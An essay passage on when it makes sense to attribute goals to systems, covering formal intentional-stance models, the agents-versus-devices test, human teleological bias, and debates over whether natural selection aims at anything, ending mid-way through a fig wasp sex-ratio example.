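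Water also behaves differently from something that wants to get downhill. William James described the difference in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings move toward a magnet much as Romeo goes to Juliet, but if someone covers the magnet with a card, the filings keep pressing against the card, whereas Romeo will find a way around a wall. A hiker who wanted to get down a mountain would climb one foot out of a hollow to descend another thousand. Water is like the filings, and a pool in the same hollow will stay there until it dries up.

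### What a hurricane does to keep going

A hurricane is a harder case than a river because it helps to maintain itself. Its energy comes from warm seawater. Air near the surface flows toward the low pressure at the center, picking up heat and water vapor. The air rises in a ring of thunderstorms around the eye, where the vapor condenses and releases the heat that evaporated it. The warm air above the center keeps the surface pressure low, so more air flows in. Stronger winds also evaporate more water, which strengthens the storm until friction and the cooler water it stirs up limit its growth. Over land, the storm loses its supply of vapor, and its winds usually drop within a day or two.

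A storm's winds maintain the conditions that the storm depends on, while a falling stone does nothing similar. Someone might see this as the beginnings of a goal. We can say with little metaphor that warm water is good for a hurricane and dry air is bad for it, and physiologists say similar things about bodies.

A candle flame maintains itself by melting its wax and drawing in fresh air. In *The Interactivist Model* (2009), Mark Bickhard distinguishes a flame from a bacterium such as *E. coli*. The flame has only one way of keeping itself going, whereas the bacterium can swim on or tumble, and switches between the two as conditions change.

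By this test, a hurricane is closer to the flame. The best evidence for a goal is that strong hurricanes often replace their inner ring of thunderstorms. A second ring forms farther out and cuts off the moist air from the first, which collapses. The storm weakens, then often grows strong again when the new ring contracts. But the same airflow produces both the weakening and the recovery, and forecasters can follow it without mentioning a goal. The surrounding winds also carry the storm along, often straight onto land, so it doesn't steer to stay over warm water. A forecaster who thought a hurricane was trying to survive would expect it to turn away from the coast, and would sometimes tell people to stay when they ought to leave.

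### The triviality problem

These verdicts depend on picking a sensible goal for the river or the storm, such as reaching the sea or surviving. If we allow any goal at all, then every behavior perfectly achieves some goal. This is called the triviality problem. For example, a stone that rolls down a hill and stops when it hits a tree never reaches the bottom, but it succeeds perfectly if its goal was to hit that tree at that moment. In general, for any behavior, we can define a utility function that gives 1 to that behavior and 0 to everything else, so that the behavior maximizes utility.

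McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, state the problem precisely. They consider a system that at each step takes one of a limited number of actions and receives one of a limited number of sensor readings. Its policy gives the probability of each action after any history of readings and actions, including histories that never occur. The policy does not describe the system's internal workings.

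To attribute a mental state to the system, an observer imagines an environment for it, which need not resemble its real surroundings. This environment takes in the system's actions and returns sensor readings. At each step it also produces a signal, either "success" or "nothing yet", which the system never receives. The way the environment responds to actions represents what the system believes about the world, and the success signal represents what the system wants. McGregor and colleagues call this imagined environment, together with its success signal, a teleo-environment.

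S(π, ε) is the probability that a system with policy π succeeds at least once in teleo-environment ε. The policy is optimal if no other policy does better, that is, if S(π′, ε) ≤ S(π, ε) for every policy π′. The observer can then consistently describe the system as a perfectly rational agent with the beliefs and the goal that ε represents.

Every system meets this condition for some environment, because a policy that ties for best counts as optimal. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), the companion paper that contains the proofs, describes a "doom environment" in which every policy has a success probability of zero. All policies tie there, so all of them are optimal. A stone therefore counts as perfectly rational if we describe it as believing that nothing it could do would help.

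That attribution fits everything equally well, so it can't be used to predict what the stone will do. An attribution is more informative if only one policy is optimal for it, because an observer can then work out the system's behavior from the attributed beliefs and goal. McGregor and colleagues prove that a system has such an attribution exactly when it is deterministic, meaning that the same history always leads to the same action.

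We can build such a world for a weathercock, for example. Suppose the weathercock has two readings, east wind and west wind, and two actions, pointing east and pointing west. It starts out pointing west, and after that it always points to where the last wind came from. In its world, east and west winds are equally likely at every step. Each step brings success with a probability of 3/4, as long as the weathercock has so far done exactly what a weathercock does. If it ever points the other way, it is in the doom environment from the next step on.

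The weathercock has a 3/4 chance of succeeding at the first step, a 15/16 chance of having succeeded by the second and a 63/64 chance by the third. In the long run its probability of success is 1. An alternative that starts out pointing east has a 3/4 chance of succeeding at the first step and no chance after that. Another alternative might copy the weathercock except that it fails to turn if the first wind is from the east. It never succeeds if that happens and the first two steps bring no success, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/32. Its chance of success is therefore 31/32. Any other departure from the weathercock's behavior also lowers the chance of success, so only that behavior is optimal.

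An observer can say that the weathercock wants success and believes that pointing any other way than it does might ruin its chances forever. But she has to know everything about its behavior before she can state this belief, so she can't use it to predict anything new. McGregor and colleagues suspect that explaining a real agent this way will rarely, if ever, be useful.

Systems that act at random are different. Suppose a coin toss leads to success with probability 0.8 if it lands heads and 0.6 if it lands tails. A fair coin then succeeds with probability 0.7, while a coin that always lands heads succeeds with probability 0.8. If heads and tails were equally good, the fair coin would be optimal, but so would a coin that always lands heads, so in neither case is the fair coin the only best policy.

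This result assumes unlimited memory. The companion paper describes an exception, in which a driver has to leave a motorway at the second exit, but the exits all look alike and she can't remember whether she has passed one. If she always turns off or always drives on, she will never take the right exit. Without memory, her best policy is to toss a fair coin at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time, and no other policy does as well. McGregor and colleagues think such limits may eventually help to separate good attributions from bad ones, but they have only begun to develop the idea.

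Requiring beliefs to change sensibly as evidence comes in does not rule out silly attributions. If an attribution is permissible at one step, the observer can update the attributed beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, and the result is permissible at the next step. The only oddity is that she has to update as if the goal had not yet been achieved, even when it probably has. For example, suppose a man needs just one letter to reach his sister and has already written to her in town. He should send the second letter to her cottage, because it matters only if the first went astray.

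Looking inside the system narrows the choice somewhat. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) ask the observer to assign a belief to each of the system's internal states. (A POMDP is a standard model of acting on incomplete information.) When a new reading changes the system's state, the belief assigned to the new state must match the one Bayes' rule prescribes, and each action must be the best one given the belief and the goal. Many ways of pairing states with beliefs fail this test. But the beliefs only have to be consistent, not correct, so a stone passes if we assign it a single unchanging belief about a world with nothing to learn or gain.

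These frameworks also can't distinguish between Searle's two driving rules, since both lead to the same driving. McGregor and colleagues admit the same limitation for beliefs. Someone can believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, but their framework treats the two beliefs as one.

### Weighing agents against devices

Since an observer can describe any system as an agent, it makes more sense to ask whether that description beats the alternatives. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, worked out a way to compare them. A device, in their terms, is a system that we describe directly by how its outputs depend on its inputs. An agent is a system that we describe by the goal its outputs serve. They calculate how probable the observed behavior is on each description and combine the results:

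P(agent | behavior) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

M_agent is the probability of the observed actions, given the sensor readings, if the system is an agent. Since we don't know which goal the agent would have, M_agent is a weighted average over all the goals under consideration. M_device is a similar average over input-output rules. The formula is Bayes' rule, starting with even odds between agent and device. If the actions have a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the agent description and 1 in 9,000 under the device description, the probability that the system is an agent is 90 percent.

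The weights can keep a trivial goal from being preferred to a simpler rule. In the most general version, a device's weight halves with every extra bit needed to describe it, so a device whose description is twenty bits longer starts with about a millionth of the weight. Orseau and colleagues suggest that goals could be weighted in a similar way. The weathercock's strange goal includes a full account of what weathercocks do, so it takes longer to write down than the plain rule "point into the wind" and gets less weight.

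Orseau and colleagues first apply the idea informally to three of Dennett's examples. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so it is easier to use Newton's laws. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, plays well just by reacting to the current position, without searching ahead. Describing this network as a device would mostly mean giving a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, so it is simpler to describe it as an agent that wants to win at Go.

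In the Go example, "It wants to win" is a short description, but predicting a move from it takes a lot of calculation to work out which moves are good. If only length matters, a device description can include the planning method too, so it never has to be much longer than the agent description. If calculation time also matters, planning time counts against device descriptions but not agent descriptions, and everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on long goals. That may be reasonable, but it makes the line between agents and devices depend partly on how somebody chose to score the descriptions.

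They tested the method in a small grid world with walls and four colored balloons, where an experimenter moved a triangle from cell to cell. Each candidate agent had one of the balloons as its goal and usually took the best step toward it. Each candidate device followed a rule that set its next move based on its last move and the contents of the cell ahead. There are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, such rules. The table converts some of their results into odds.

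| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The triangle that took 66 steps still counts as an agent because its balloon was hard to reach, which made up for the detours. The random triangle shows how the formula can mislead. Both descriptions explained its moves poorly, but the formula allows only those two, so it gave a 92 percent probability that the triangle was a device. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was also classified as a device. An observer might have said it wanted to avoid walls, but none of the four candidate agents had that goal.

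In the most revealing trial, the triangle set off toward one balloon and then turned toward another. The odds favored the device description of this path by about a trillion to one when each agent could have only one goal, but they favored the agent description by about 700 trillion to one when agents could occasionally change goals.

McGregor and colleagues doubt that anyone can tell agents from non-agents in this way, even in principle. Orseau and colleagues assume that we already have well-defined classes of agents and devices. But if an agent may have any goal in any imaginable environment, then every deterministic system is the unique best agent for some goal in some environment, and no deterministic behavior belongs to devices alone. Whether a system counts as an agent then depends entirely on which candidates are considered and how they are weighted.

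That seems right, but it is a less serious problem than it might appear. Orseau and colleagues call their definition relative and say that the probability depends on the observer's biases and background knowledge. An observer who has settled on a reasonable set of goals can still find that those goals help predict some systems and not others. McGregor and colleagues say their own framework lacks this part of Dennett's view. Later measures, such as maximum entropy goal-directedness for trained programs, also build on the idea that a goal should be attributed to a system only if it helps predict the system's behavior.

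### How readily people see purpose

Orseau and colleagues left open whether their odds match human judgments. People often attribute goals on slight evidence. When a paramecium, a single-celled organism, bumps into an obstacle, it reverses the beat of its cilia, backs away and swims off in another direction. Johnson-Laird remarks that it is natural to suppose the paramecium has noticed the obstacle and decided on a new course.

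In the classic experiment, reported in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel (1944) showed students a film about two and a half minutes long. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around, and in and out of, a rectangle with a flap that opened and shut like a door. The researchers asked one group of 34 students to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms. The others wrote about living things, mostly people, and many told a connected story with fights and chases.

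This was not necessarily a mistake. A story about a bully covered most of the film in a few lines, whereas a list of positions and angles would have been long and unhelpful. Heider and Simmel had also arranged every movement themselves, so the movements did reflect real intentions, though they were the filmmakers' rather than the triangles'.

Mistakes about purpose are easier to identify in experiments by the psychologist Deborah Kelemen. In *The Human Function Compunction*, Kelemen and Rosset (2009) asked American undergraduates to judge explanations as true or false. Some explanations wrongly gave natural things a purpose, such as the claim that the sun makes light so that plants can photosynthesize. Students who had only about three seconds for each sentence accepted more of these than students with no time limit.

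Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional Physical Scientists Display Tenacious Teleological Tendencies*, tested physical scientists at leading American universities in the same way. The scientists accepted roughly 30 percent of the false purpose explanations when they had 3.2 seconds for each sentence, and roughly 15 percent when they had no time limit. They still judged the control sentences accurately, so they were not just guessing. They accepted fewer purpose explanations than undergraduates did, but about as many as humanities scholars. A long education seems to reduce the tendency to accept these explanations, but scientific training seems to add little to that effect.

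Kelemen and colleagues conclude that explaining things by their purpose is a default that people never quite lose. A milder reading is that someone in a hurry may take "so that" to mean "with the result that", which makes it nearly true that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe. Accepting that something has a purpose is also different from thinking that it has intentions. A person who agrees that the sun shines for the sake of plants may think that God made it for that purpose, but very few people think that the sun itself intends to help plants.

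## Natural selection as a process: does evolution aim at anything?

Most biologists would accept that eagles have wings so that they can fly. Wings spread by natural selection among the ancestors of eagles because of what wings did for them. The sun, by contrast, does not shine so that plants can photosynthesize, since it would shine just the same without plants. Natural selection therefore lets biologists legitimately say what a wing is for, but this leaves open whether the process that made the wing had a goal itself.

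Natural selection needs only variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction. Suppose some beetles live on green leaves, and 1 percent of them have a mutation that makes them green instead of brown. As the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith explains in *It Got Eaten* (2010), new variants have ordinary physical causes, and being useful doesn't make a variant more likely to appear. Green beetles tend to have green offspring. Birds overlook some of them, so a green beetle leaves 1.1 surviving offspring for every one a brown beetle leaves, and the ratio of green to brown grows by 10 percent each generation. Luck aside, half the beetles are green after about 48 generations and 99 percent after about 96, without anything having compared the two colors.

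Selection can produce eyes and wings, which are far more complex than a change of color, because its results accumulate. A later mutation for a less shiny shell would appear among beetles that are already green, so the two improvements don't have to arise together by luck. The results also look cleverer than the process was. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, points out that evolution may well have made all the stupid moves too, but they failed and disappeared from view.

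Evolution has left some bad designs in living animals. The nerve to a mammal's larynx runs from the head down to the heart, loops around the aorta and comes back up to the neck. In a giraffe, this detour adds about fifteen feet of unnecessary nerve. The route was short in fishlike ancestors and lengthened gradually as necks grew. An engineer would have rerouted the nerve at some point, but selection cannot favor a change that is harmful now because it would be useful later. Animals with the harmful change leave fewer offspring, whatever their descendants might have gained.

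### Does selection maximize fitness?

Even a process without foresight might reliably push in one direction, as gravity does. The obvious candidate is fitness, roughly the number of surviving offspring that an organism can expect to have. R. A. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, from 1930, seems to prove the point. According to the theorem, the rate at which selection increases mean fitness equals the genetic variance in fitness at that time. For organisms that simply copy themselves, generation by generation, it becomes:

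change in mean fitness = variance in fitness / mean fitness

If half of a population leaves two offspring each and the other half leaves four, the mean number of offspring is 3 and the variance is 1. In the next generation the more fertile type makes up two thirds of the population, so the mean is 3⅓. The increase of one third equals the variance divided by the original mean. Since a variance is never negative, mean fitness apparently can't go down.

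Fisher's theorem covers less than it seems to. In sexual species, it applies only to the part of the variance that comes from adding up the effects of individual genes. More important, Fisher was describing only the change that selection causes while the environment stays the same. He attributed everything else to changes in the environment, which for him included the other members of an organism's population.

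A prisoner's dilemma shows how much this matters. Organisms meet in random pairs, and each one either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators leave three offspring each, and two defectors leave one each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector leaves five and the cooperator none. Offspring behave like their parents. If 90 percent of the population cooperates, the averages are:

cooperators: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7

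defectors: 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6

whole population: 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 2.89

Defectors do better, so they spread, and mean fitness falls toward 1.

| Generation | Cooperators | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.89 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.69 |
| 4 | 48% | 2.21 |
| 6 | 16% | 1.45 |
| 8 | 0.7% | 1.02 |

Fisher's theorem still holds here. If cooperators had gone on leaving 2.7 offspring and defectors 4.6, the first generation's shift toward defectors would have raised the mean to 3.00, as the theorem predicts. But having more defectors reduces the average number of offspring to 2.52 for cooperators and 4.36 for defectors, so the mean is 2.82.

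Such cases are not unusual. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, says evolutionary theory does not predict a general rise in fitness. A trait's success often depends on how common it is or how crowded the population is, and the average number of offspring couldn't keep rising anyway, because food and space run out. Sober still allows that selection can lead to the best available trait. Many models predict that it will, including the green beetle example.

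The philosopher Samir Okasha reached a similar view in his 2018 book, *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, after examining Fisher's theorem and later attempts to prove that selection maximizes something. In a review with the same title, Wilson reports Okasha's conclusion that no theoretical argument justifies the general claim. Biologists who expect a trait to be the best possible need evidence about that trait.

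### Organisms as agents and selection as an agent

The term "natural selection" suggests a chooser. Darwin took it from the work of breeders, and Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered the process independently, thought it too anthropomorphic. According to American Scientist, Wallace preferred Herbert Spencer's "survival of the fittest". Many later writers have instead personified the process as Mother Nature.

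Okasha uses the term "agential thinking" for when biologists treat evolved things, or natural selection itself, as agents with goals. The agent may be something that selection has produced, as when a biologist says that a cactus grows spines to protect itself from animals that would eat it. Or it may be selection itself, as when a biologist says that Mother Nature chose spines for the cactus. Okasha thinks the first use is often justified, provided that the organism's traits serve a common purpose, but that the second often goes too far and causes confusion.

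The prisoner's dilemma shows that an organism can be easier to treat as an agent than selection is. Given whom it meets, each defector leaves as many offspring as it could, since it would have left fewer by cooperating. A biologist who treats it as an agent pursuing its own reproduction will therefore predict its behavior correctly. If selection is the agent, it is hard to say what its goal was. The goal can't have been the fitness of the population, which selection has reduced by almost two thirds. If we say that the goal was to spread defectors, we are only inferring it from the result, and we could say in the same way that a stone wanted to hit the tree it hit.

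Okasha grounds the first use in facts about organisms, which pursue things, adjust their behavior to circumstances, and have traits that evolved because of the advantages they gave. Natural selection has little like this. None of its traits evolved for its benefit, and it can't weigh an option before some organism has lived with it, so it doesn't choose in the ordinary sense. Talk of selection choosing does little harm in simple cases, because green beetles really do become more common. It misleads when people infer from it that whatever has evolved must be good for the species or for anything else.

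### Could selection favor one of two inseparable traits?

Breeders know which trait they are breeding for, even when another trait always comes with it. If selection has no mind, it might seem unable to favor one of the two over the other. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used this argument to attack the theory of natural selection in *Against Darwinism* (2008), and he expanded the attack with the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). Both accepted that species evolved from common ancestors but doubted that selection could explain how.

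Fodor's example is a frog that snaps at flies. If every small black dot in the air around its pond is a fly, then frogs that snap at flies and frogs that snap at black dots catch the same things and leave equally many offspring. If selection preserves the first kind, it preserves the second, because they are the same frogs. But the claim that there was selection *for* catching flies is more specific. Replacing "flies" with "black dots" could make a true claim false, just as Anna can hope that Jones will marry her sister without hoping that the Mad Strangler will, even if they are the same man.

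According to Fodor, the difference depends on what would have happened in other circumstances, such as a pond where most of the black dots were airgun pellets. If selection was for catching flies, it would not have favored the same snapping there. Fodor could think of only two things that might make such a claim true.

A mind is one thing that can settle which of two linked traits is being selected for. Suppose Granny grows zinnias to sell, and the ones that fetch the best prices happen to have the largest roots. She is selecting for price and not for roots, because if buyers began to prefer plants with small roots, she would grow those. Natural selection has no such intentions, and Fodor adds that Mother Nature can't supply them because she doesn't exist.

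A law of nature could also determine which of two inseparable traits selection was for, since laws cover cases that never arise. But Fodor doubts that there are laws about which traits win. Being green helps an animal only against a green background, and even then it might hide the animal from mates as well as from predators. Being large is sometimes an advantage and sometimes not. Fodor concludes that if there is neither a mind nor a law, the theory can't determine which trait selection was for.

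Most replies appeal to causes. On Sober's definition, there is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms to reproduce more. Every heart both pumps blood and makes thumping noises, but there was selection only for pumping, because only pumping kept animals alive. Sober compares this to a toy in which colored balls fall through holes. All the small balls, and no others, are green, but they reach the bottom because they are small, so the toy sorts by size even though it does not represent size.

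The toy also helps with Fodor's point about substitution. "It fell through because it was small" is true, and "it fell through because it was green" is false, although "small" and "green" pick out the same balls. So swapping words that pick out the same things can also make a causal explanation false, even when the explanation isn't about anybody's mind.

Godfrey-Smith suggests thinking about individual deaths. Suppose that a beetle's outer color always goes with the color of some internal part. A bird sees a brown beetle against a leaf and eats it. The outer color contributed to the beetle's death, but the inner color did not. The same can be true of a thousand beetles, in which case there has been selection against the outer color. Looking at what the trait does tells us what would have happened without it, so we don't need to examine imaginary environments first.

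Finding out what a trait does can be difficult. Richard Lewontin noted in The New York Review of Books that a characteristic may have spread only as a side effect of some other difference in development or biochemistry. Biologists can sometimes separate two traits by experiment, for example by disabling one of two genes that always occur together, then the other, then both. They can't do this with animals that died millions of years ago. Not knowing which trait mattered is a familiar kind of problem in any historical science, and it is different from the problem Fodor claimed to have found.

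In replies added to the paperback edition, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini said they had never denied that one trait can cause reproductive success while its companion does nothing, or that scientists can discover which trait is the cause. They denied that natural selection could tell the difference, because it can't run experiments or look inside an animal. Godfrey-Smith's answer to this line of thought is that once birds have eaten beetles because of their outer color, selection against that color has already happened, and nothing more is needed. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini object to treating selection as an agent, but here they seem to require it to act as one.

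They also objected that if "selection for a trait" just means that the trait causes reproductive success, we can't explain the success by saying that there was selection for the trait, any more than we can explain why John is unmarried by saying that he is a bachelor. This is correct, but biologists want to explain why nearly all the beetles are green now. The answer is that being green helped the beetles' ancestors avoid birds 96 generations earlier, which is a different fact from the one being explained.

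Sober also disputes the claim about laws. If a population of 80 males and 20 females produces 200 offspring, males average 2.5 offspring and females average 10, because every offspring has one father and one mother. Parents who produce only daughters will therefore have more grandchildren than parents who produce only sons. This reasoning, which is also Fisher's, holds for any species with random mating in which sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, and we can also use it to predict what would happen if females were the majority. Sober thinks such models are true by mathematics alone, so some philosophers would not call them laws. But they support claims about what would have happened, which is all Fodor's argument requires of a law.

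Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini answered that a general theory would have to be hopelessly complicated. The law of gravity involves only masses and distances, but laws of fitness would have to account for every kind of creature and every kind of environment. This is a good reason to doubt that a single law covers all adaptations, but it does not count against the smaller theories biologists mostly have, such as those about sex ratios, foraging or cooperation.

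The frog is still a harder case than the heart. An experimenter could stop a heart's pumping without stopping its thumping, or the reverse, but "catching a fly" and "catching a black dot" describe the same snap of the frog's tongue. We can learn from studying causes that something small, dark and moving triggered the snap, and that the snap helped the frog because the thing was food. Evolutionary theory can use both facts, but neither settles whether the signal in the frog's brain means "fly" or "black dot". Fodor's argument therefore fails against the theory of selection, but it raises a real problem for anyone who hopes to work out the content of thoughts from the history of selection.

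### Dennett on where human intentionality comes from

Dennett does hope to determine content from that history. If the frog swallows a lead pellet, we can say that its eye wrongly signaled a fly, or that it correctly signaled a dark moving spot and the mistake occurred at some later stage. Which interpretation is more useful depends on what the signal is for. Where two interpretations are equally well supported, he accepts that no further fact makes one of them right, as with the two interpretations of Ella. He adds that human thoughts, like the states of the drink machine in Panama, get their meaning from what they are for.

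He supports this with a thought experiment. Suppose you want to see the 25th century, and the only way is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. Someone might build a road through any fixed site, so you put the capsule inside a giant robot that can find energy and move away from danger. You can't guide it while asleep, so it must make its own plans. Other people have had the same idea, so it must also compete and form alliances with their robots. It may set itself projects that take a century, and another robot may talk it into abandoning you.

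Many philosophers would say that this robot doesn't really plan anything, and that its states have only derived intentionality because somebody built it for a purpose. Dennett replies that if being built to serve something else makes the robot's intentionality derived, then ours is derived too. In the biologist Richard Dawkins's account, organisms are survival machines that evolved because they preserved genes, though people can ignore that purpose and choose others. Dennett writes that a shopping list in the head has no more intrinsic intentionality than one on paper.

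An obvious objection is that genes have no purposes to pass on. They are among the clearest examples of things that only act as if they had goals, and it seems odd for real meaning to come from a metaphor. Dennett agrees that genes are stupid and that selection represents nothing, but he thinks selection still responds to reasons. Hearts spread because they circulated blood, not because of their rhythm, so there was a reason for hearts before anyone could think of it. He thinks that if any intentionality is original, meaning that it comes from no further source, it belongs to natural selection.

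That last step seems unnecessary, because the causal account of selection explains how hearts spread because they pump, without anything appreciating a reason. The falling balls respond to size in much the same way. Dennett could say that "responding to a reason" means no more than this. He argues that biologists would miss useful patterns if they gave up such language. That may be true, but it defends the language and doesn't show that selection has anything the balls lack.

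Fred Dretske, another philosopher, objected that an organism's own learning can give its states a meaning that no designer assigned. On this view, the robot might acquire original intentionality after some time in the world, though it could not have any when it left the workshop. Dennett borrows a reply from Fodor that any choice of when the learning stops and the meaning becomes fixed is arbitrary. He adds that if learning can give states meaning within a lifetime, selection should be able to do so over many generations. A newly hatched cuckoo, for example, rolls the other eggs out of the nest without having learned to. It presumably doesn't know why, but the behavior still has a purpose.

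Others find Dennett's conclusion incredible in their own case. Saul Kripke, discussing a skeptic who doubts that anyone means addition by "plus", voiced the thought that surely I know directly what I mean. Dennett thinks we should give up this illusion. He imagines people who use the word "glug" for the explosive gas in their marshes, which has always been methane. If a visitor shows them acetylene and they call it glug, there may be no fact about whether they have made a mistake. That is plausible for glug, because the difference between the two gases has never mattered in their lives, but it is much less plausible that all our thoughts are like this.

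"Derived" also covers two different relations. The words on a shopping list mean "milk" because people use them that way. Evolution explains how people became able to think about milk, but it doesn't follow that their thoughts get their meaning from evolution the way the list gets its meaning from them. Dennett's robot does show that being made for a purpose is a poor reason to deny that something has thoughts of its own. One could conclude that the robot's thoughts are as much its own as ours are. Searle could reject both conclusions, since he bases the difference on consciousness, not on a thing's origin.

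### Trends that look like goals

A process may still be goal-directed in the weaker sense, which requires only persistence and plasticity. Daniel McShea argues that most large trends in evolution would qualify, if they occurred and were not due to chance. In field theory's terms, the lineage is what moves and its ecology is the field.

McShea's best example is the white-throated rail. Rails from Madagascar settled on Aldabra, an island in the Seychelles that probably had no predators, and their descendants lost the ability to fly. The sea then rose over the island and wiped them out. After the island emerged again, rails from Madagascar recolonized it and lost the ability to fly a second time. Within each period, selection presumably kept correcting random departures from flightlessness. McShea does not suggest that this outcome was intended or inevitable.

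He accepts the complaint that he has only restated natural selection. He means the restatement to show what selection has in common with a torpedo or a bacterium following food. In the prisoner's dilemma, the population moves toward universal defection from any mixture of the two types, and it goes back if a few cooperators turn up later. By the standard of persistence and plasticity, universal defection is the population's goal. The restatement therefore shows that a population can be reliably directed toward an outcome that leaves its members with a third of the offspring they could have had.

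The theory is less convincing about trends that come from a boundary. If the first birds were about as small as a bird can be, their descendants could only stay that size or get bigger, and average size would rise as species multiplied, even if being larger gave no general advantage. McShea counts this as goal-directed as long as the lower limit is physical, for example because smaller birds would die. But if a medium-sized species shrank a little, nothing would push it back toward its former size. Only species near the limit meet any resistance, so the trend seems to have a lower limit rather than a goal.

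### Evolution as a learning process

People have also compared selection to learning, and part of the comparison is exact. The first rule below describes how each type's share of the population changes when organisms copy themselves, and the second is Bayes' rule.

new share = old share × fitness / mean fitness

new probability = old probability × likelihood / probability of the evidence

The green beetles' share of the population grows like the probability of a hypothesis that starts at 1 percent and gains support of 1.1 to 1 from each new piece of evidence. After 48 pieces of evidence, the hypothesis is about as likely as not. Bayes' rule only redistributes confidence among hypotheses that somebody has already thought of, and selection likewise only changes the proportions of beetle types that already exist. New types come from mutation, which occurs regardless of what would be useful.

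Godfrey-Smith argues that human learning, unlike natural selection, is only partly trial and error. People can also try something because it seems likely to work, learn by watching others, and reason through a problem. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini had likened Darwin's theory to the behaviorism of B. F. Skinner, who explained learning by the rewards that follow behavior, and they expected the two theories to fail together. Godfrey-Smith replies that selection can work by trial and error even if the brains it produced mostly do not.

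Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argued in 2016 that evolution can do better than blind trial and error. Genes switch one another on and off, and mutations can strengthen or weaken these connections, much as training changes the connections in an artificial neural network. In earlier simulations by Watson and colleagues, selection alternated between several patterns of traits. The network evolved connections between genes that were active together in the favored patterns, and development could then produce one of those complete patterns from a random starting point. Mutations still occurred at random, but the network biased their effects on the organism toward combinations that had worked before.

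In simulations that Kostas Kouvaris, Watson and others published in 2017, some evolved networks also produced new combinations of familiar parts, which selection had never favored but which fitted the same general scheme. Others could produce little besides what selection had favored in the past. Machine learning has the same problem, called overfitting, and similar remedies helped in the simulations: some noise in the environment and a penalty for each connection between genes.

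This gives a lineage something that can look like foresight. If future environments resemble past ones, its mutations will produce useful variants more often than chance would. If they don't, the same patterns of development may get in the way. It also makes evolution more like learning without making it more like wanting, since a program that fits a line to points learns from data, and no one thinks it wants a good fit. Such a program does at least have a fixed measure of error to reduce. The cooperators and defectors have no such measure, because what counts as success for each type changes as the population changes, as if each change of belief in Bayesian updating also changed the evidence.

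## Organisms and genes: when biologists speak of strategies and interests

A population of cooperators and defectors has no fixed standard of success, but a biologist can still ask what would be best for one of its members. Evolutionary biologists routinely do this when they write that a mother wasp "decides" how many sons to have, or that a gene has an "interest" in destroying its rivals, though hardly any of them think that wasps calculate or that genes want anything.

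Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, defends talk of strategies and interests in biology. A biologist who says that a trait has an optimum must have in mind some agent with a goal, because the best value of the trait is the one that best serves that goal. Organisms need not reach the optimum, and Gardner thinks that none ever quite does. Biologists can still use it to predict what will happen when circumstances change, and then check the prediction by observation.

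### Helping a relative

The obvious goal to give an organism is to have as many surviving offspring as it can. But many animals help others at a cost to themselves, and in 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when selection favors this. According to Hamilton's rule, it does so when

rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the recipient has, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness is roughly the chance that the recipient has inherited the same copy of a given gene from a shared ancestor. It is 0.5 for full siblings and 0.25 for half siblings.

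Suppose a bird can give up one chick of its own to help its sister raise three more. Its relatedness to a full sister is 0.5, and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the one chick lost, so a gene that leads birds to help will spread. Relatedness to a half sister is 0.25, which gives only 0.75, so a gene for giving her the same help would not spread. A bird that helped only when the result exceeded the number of chicks it lost would behave as if it were trying to maximize its inclusive fitness, which counts its own offspring plus its effects on relatives' offspring, weighted by relatedness.

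Relatedness can also reverse the prisoner's dilemma in which defectors took over. Suppose that half of all meetings are with a close relative of the same type, and the rest are random. If 90 percent of the population cooperates, a cooperator now meets another cooperator 95 percent of the time, while a defector meets one only 45 percent of the time. The average numbers of offspring are:

cooperators: 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 0 = 2.85

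defectors: 0.45 × 5 + 0.55 × 1 = 2.80

Cooperators do better in every other mixture too, so they take over.

Gardner uses these results to answer Okasha, who had warned that Fisher's fundamental theorem doesn't show that selection produces perfect adaptation. Gardner thinks the theorem matters because it identifies the agent and its goal. When relatives don't interact, the agent is the individual organism and the goal is its own fitness. When they do, the goal is inclusive fitness, according to a modified version of the theorem.

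### How many sons should a fig wasp have?

A female fig wasp enters a fig and lays her eggs in the flowers inside. Her offspring mature and mate inside the fig, and then the young females fly off to find other figs. If she was the only mother there, her sons can mate only with her daughters. If 50 of her 100 eggs become sons, she will have 50 mated daughters. But if 10 sons are enough to mate with all their sisters, she could have 90 mated daughters instead.

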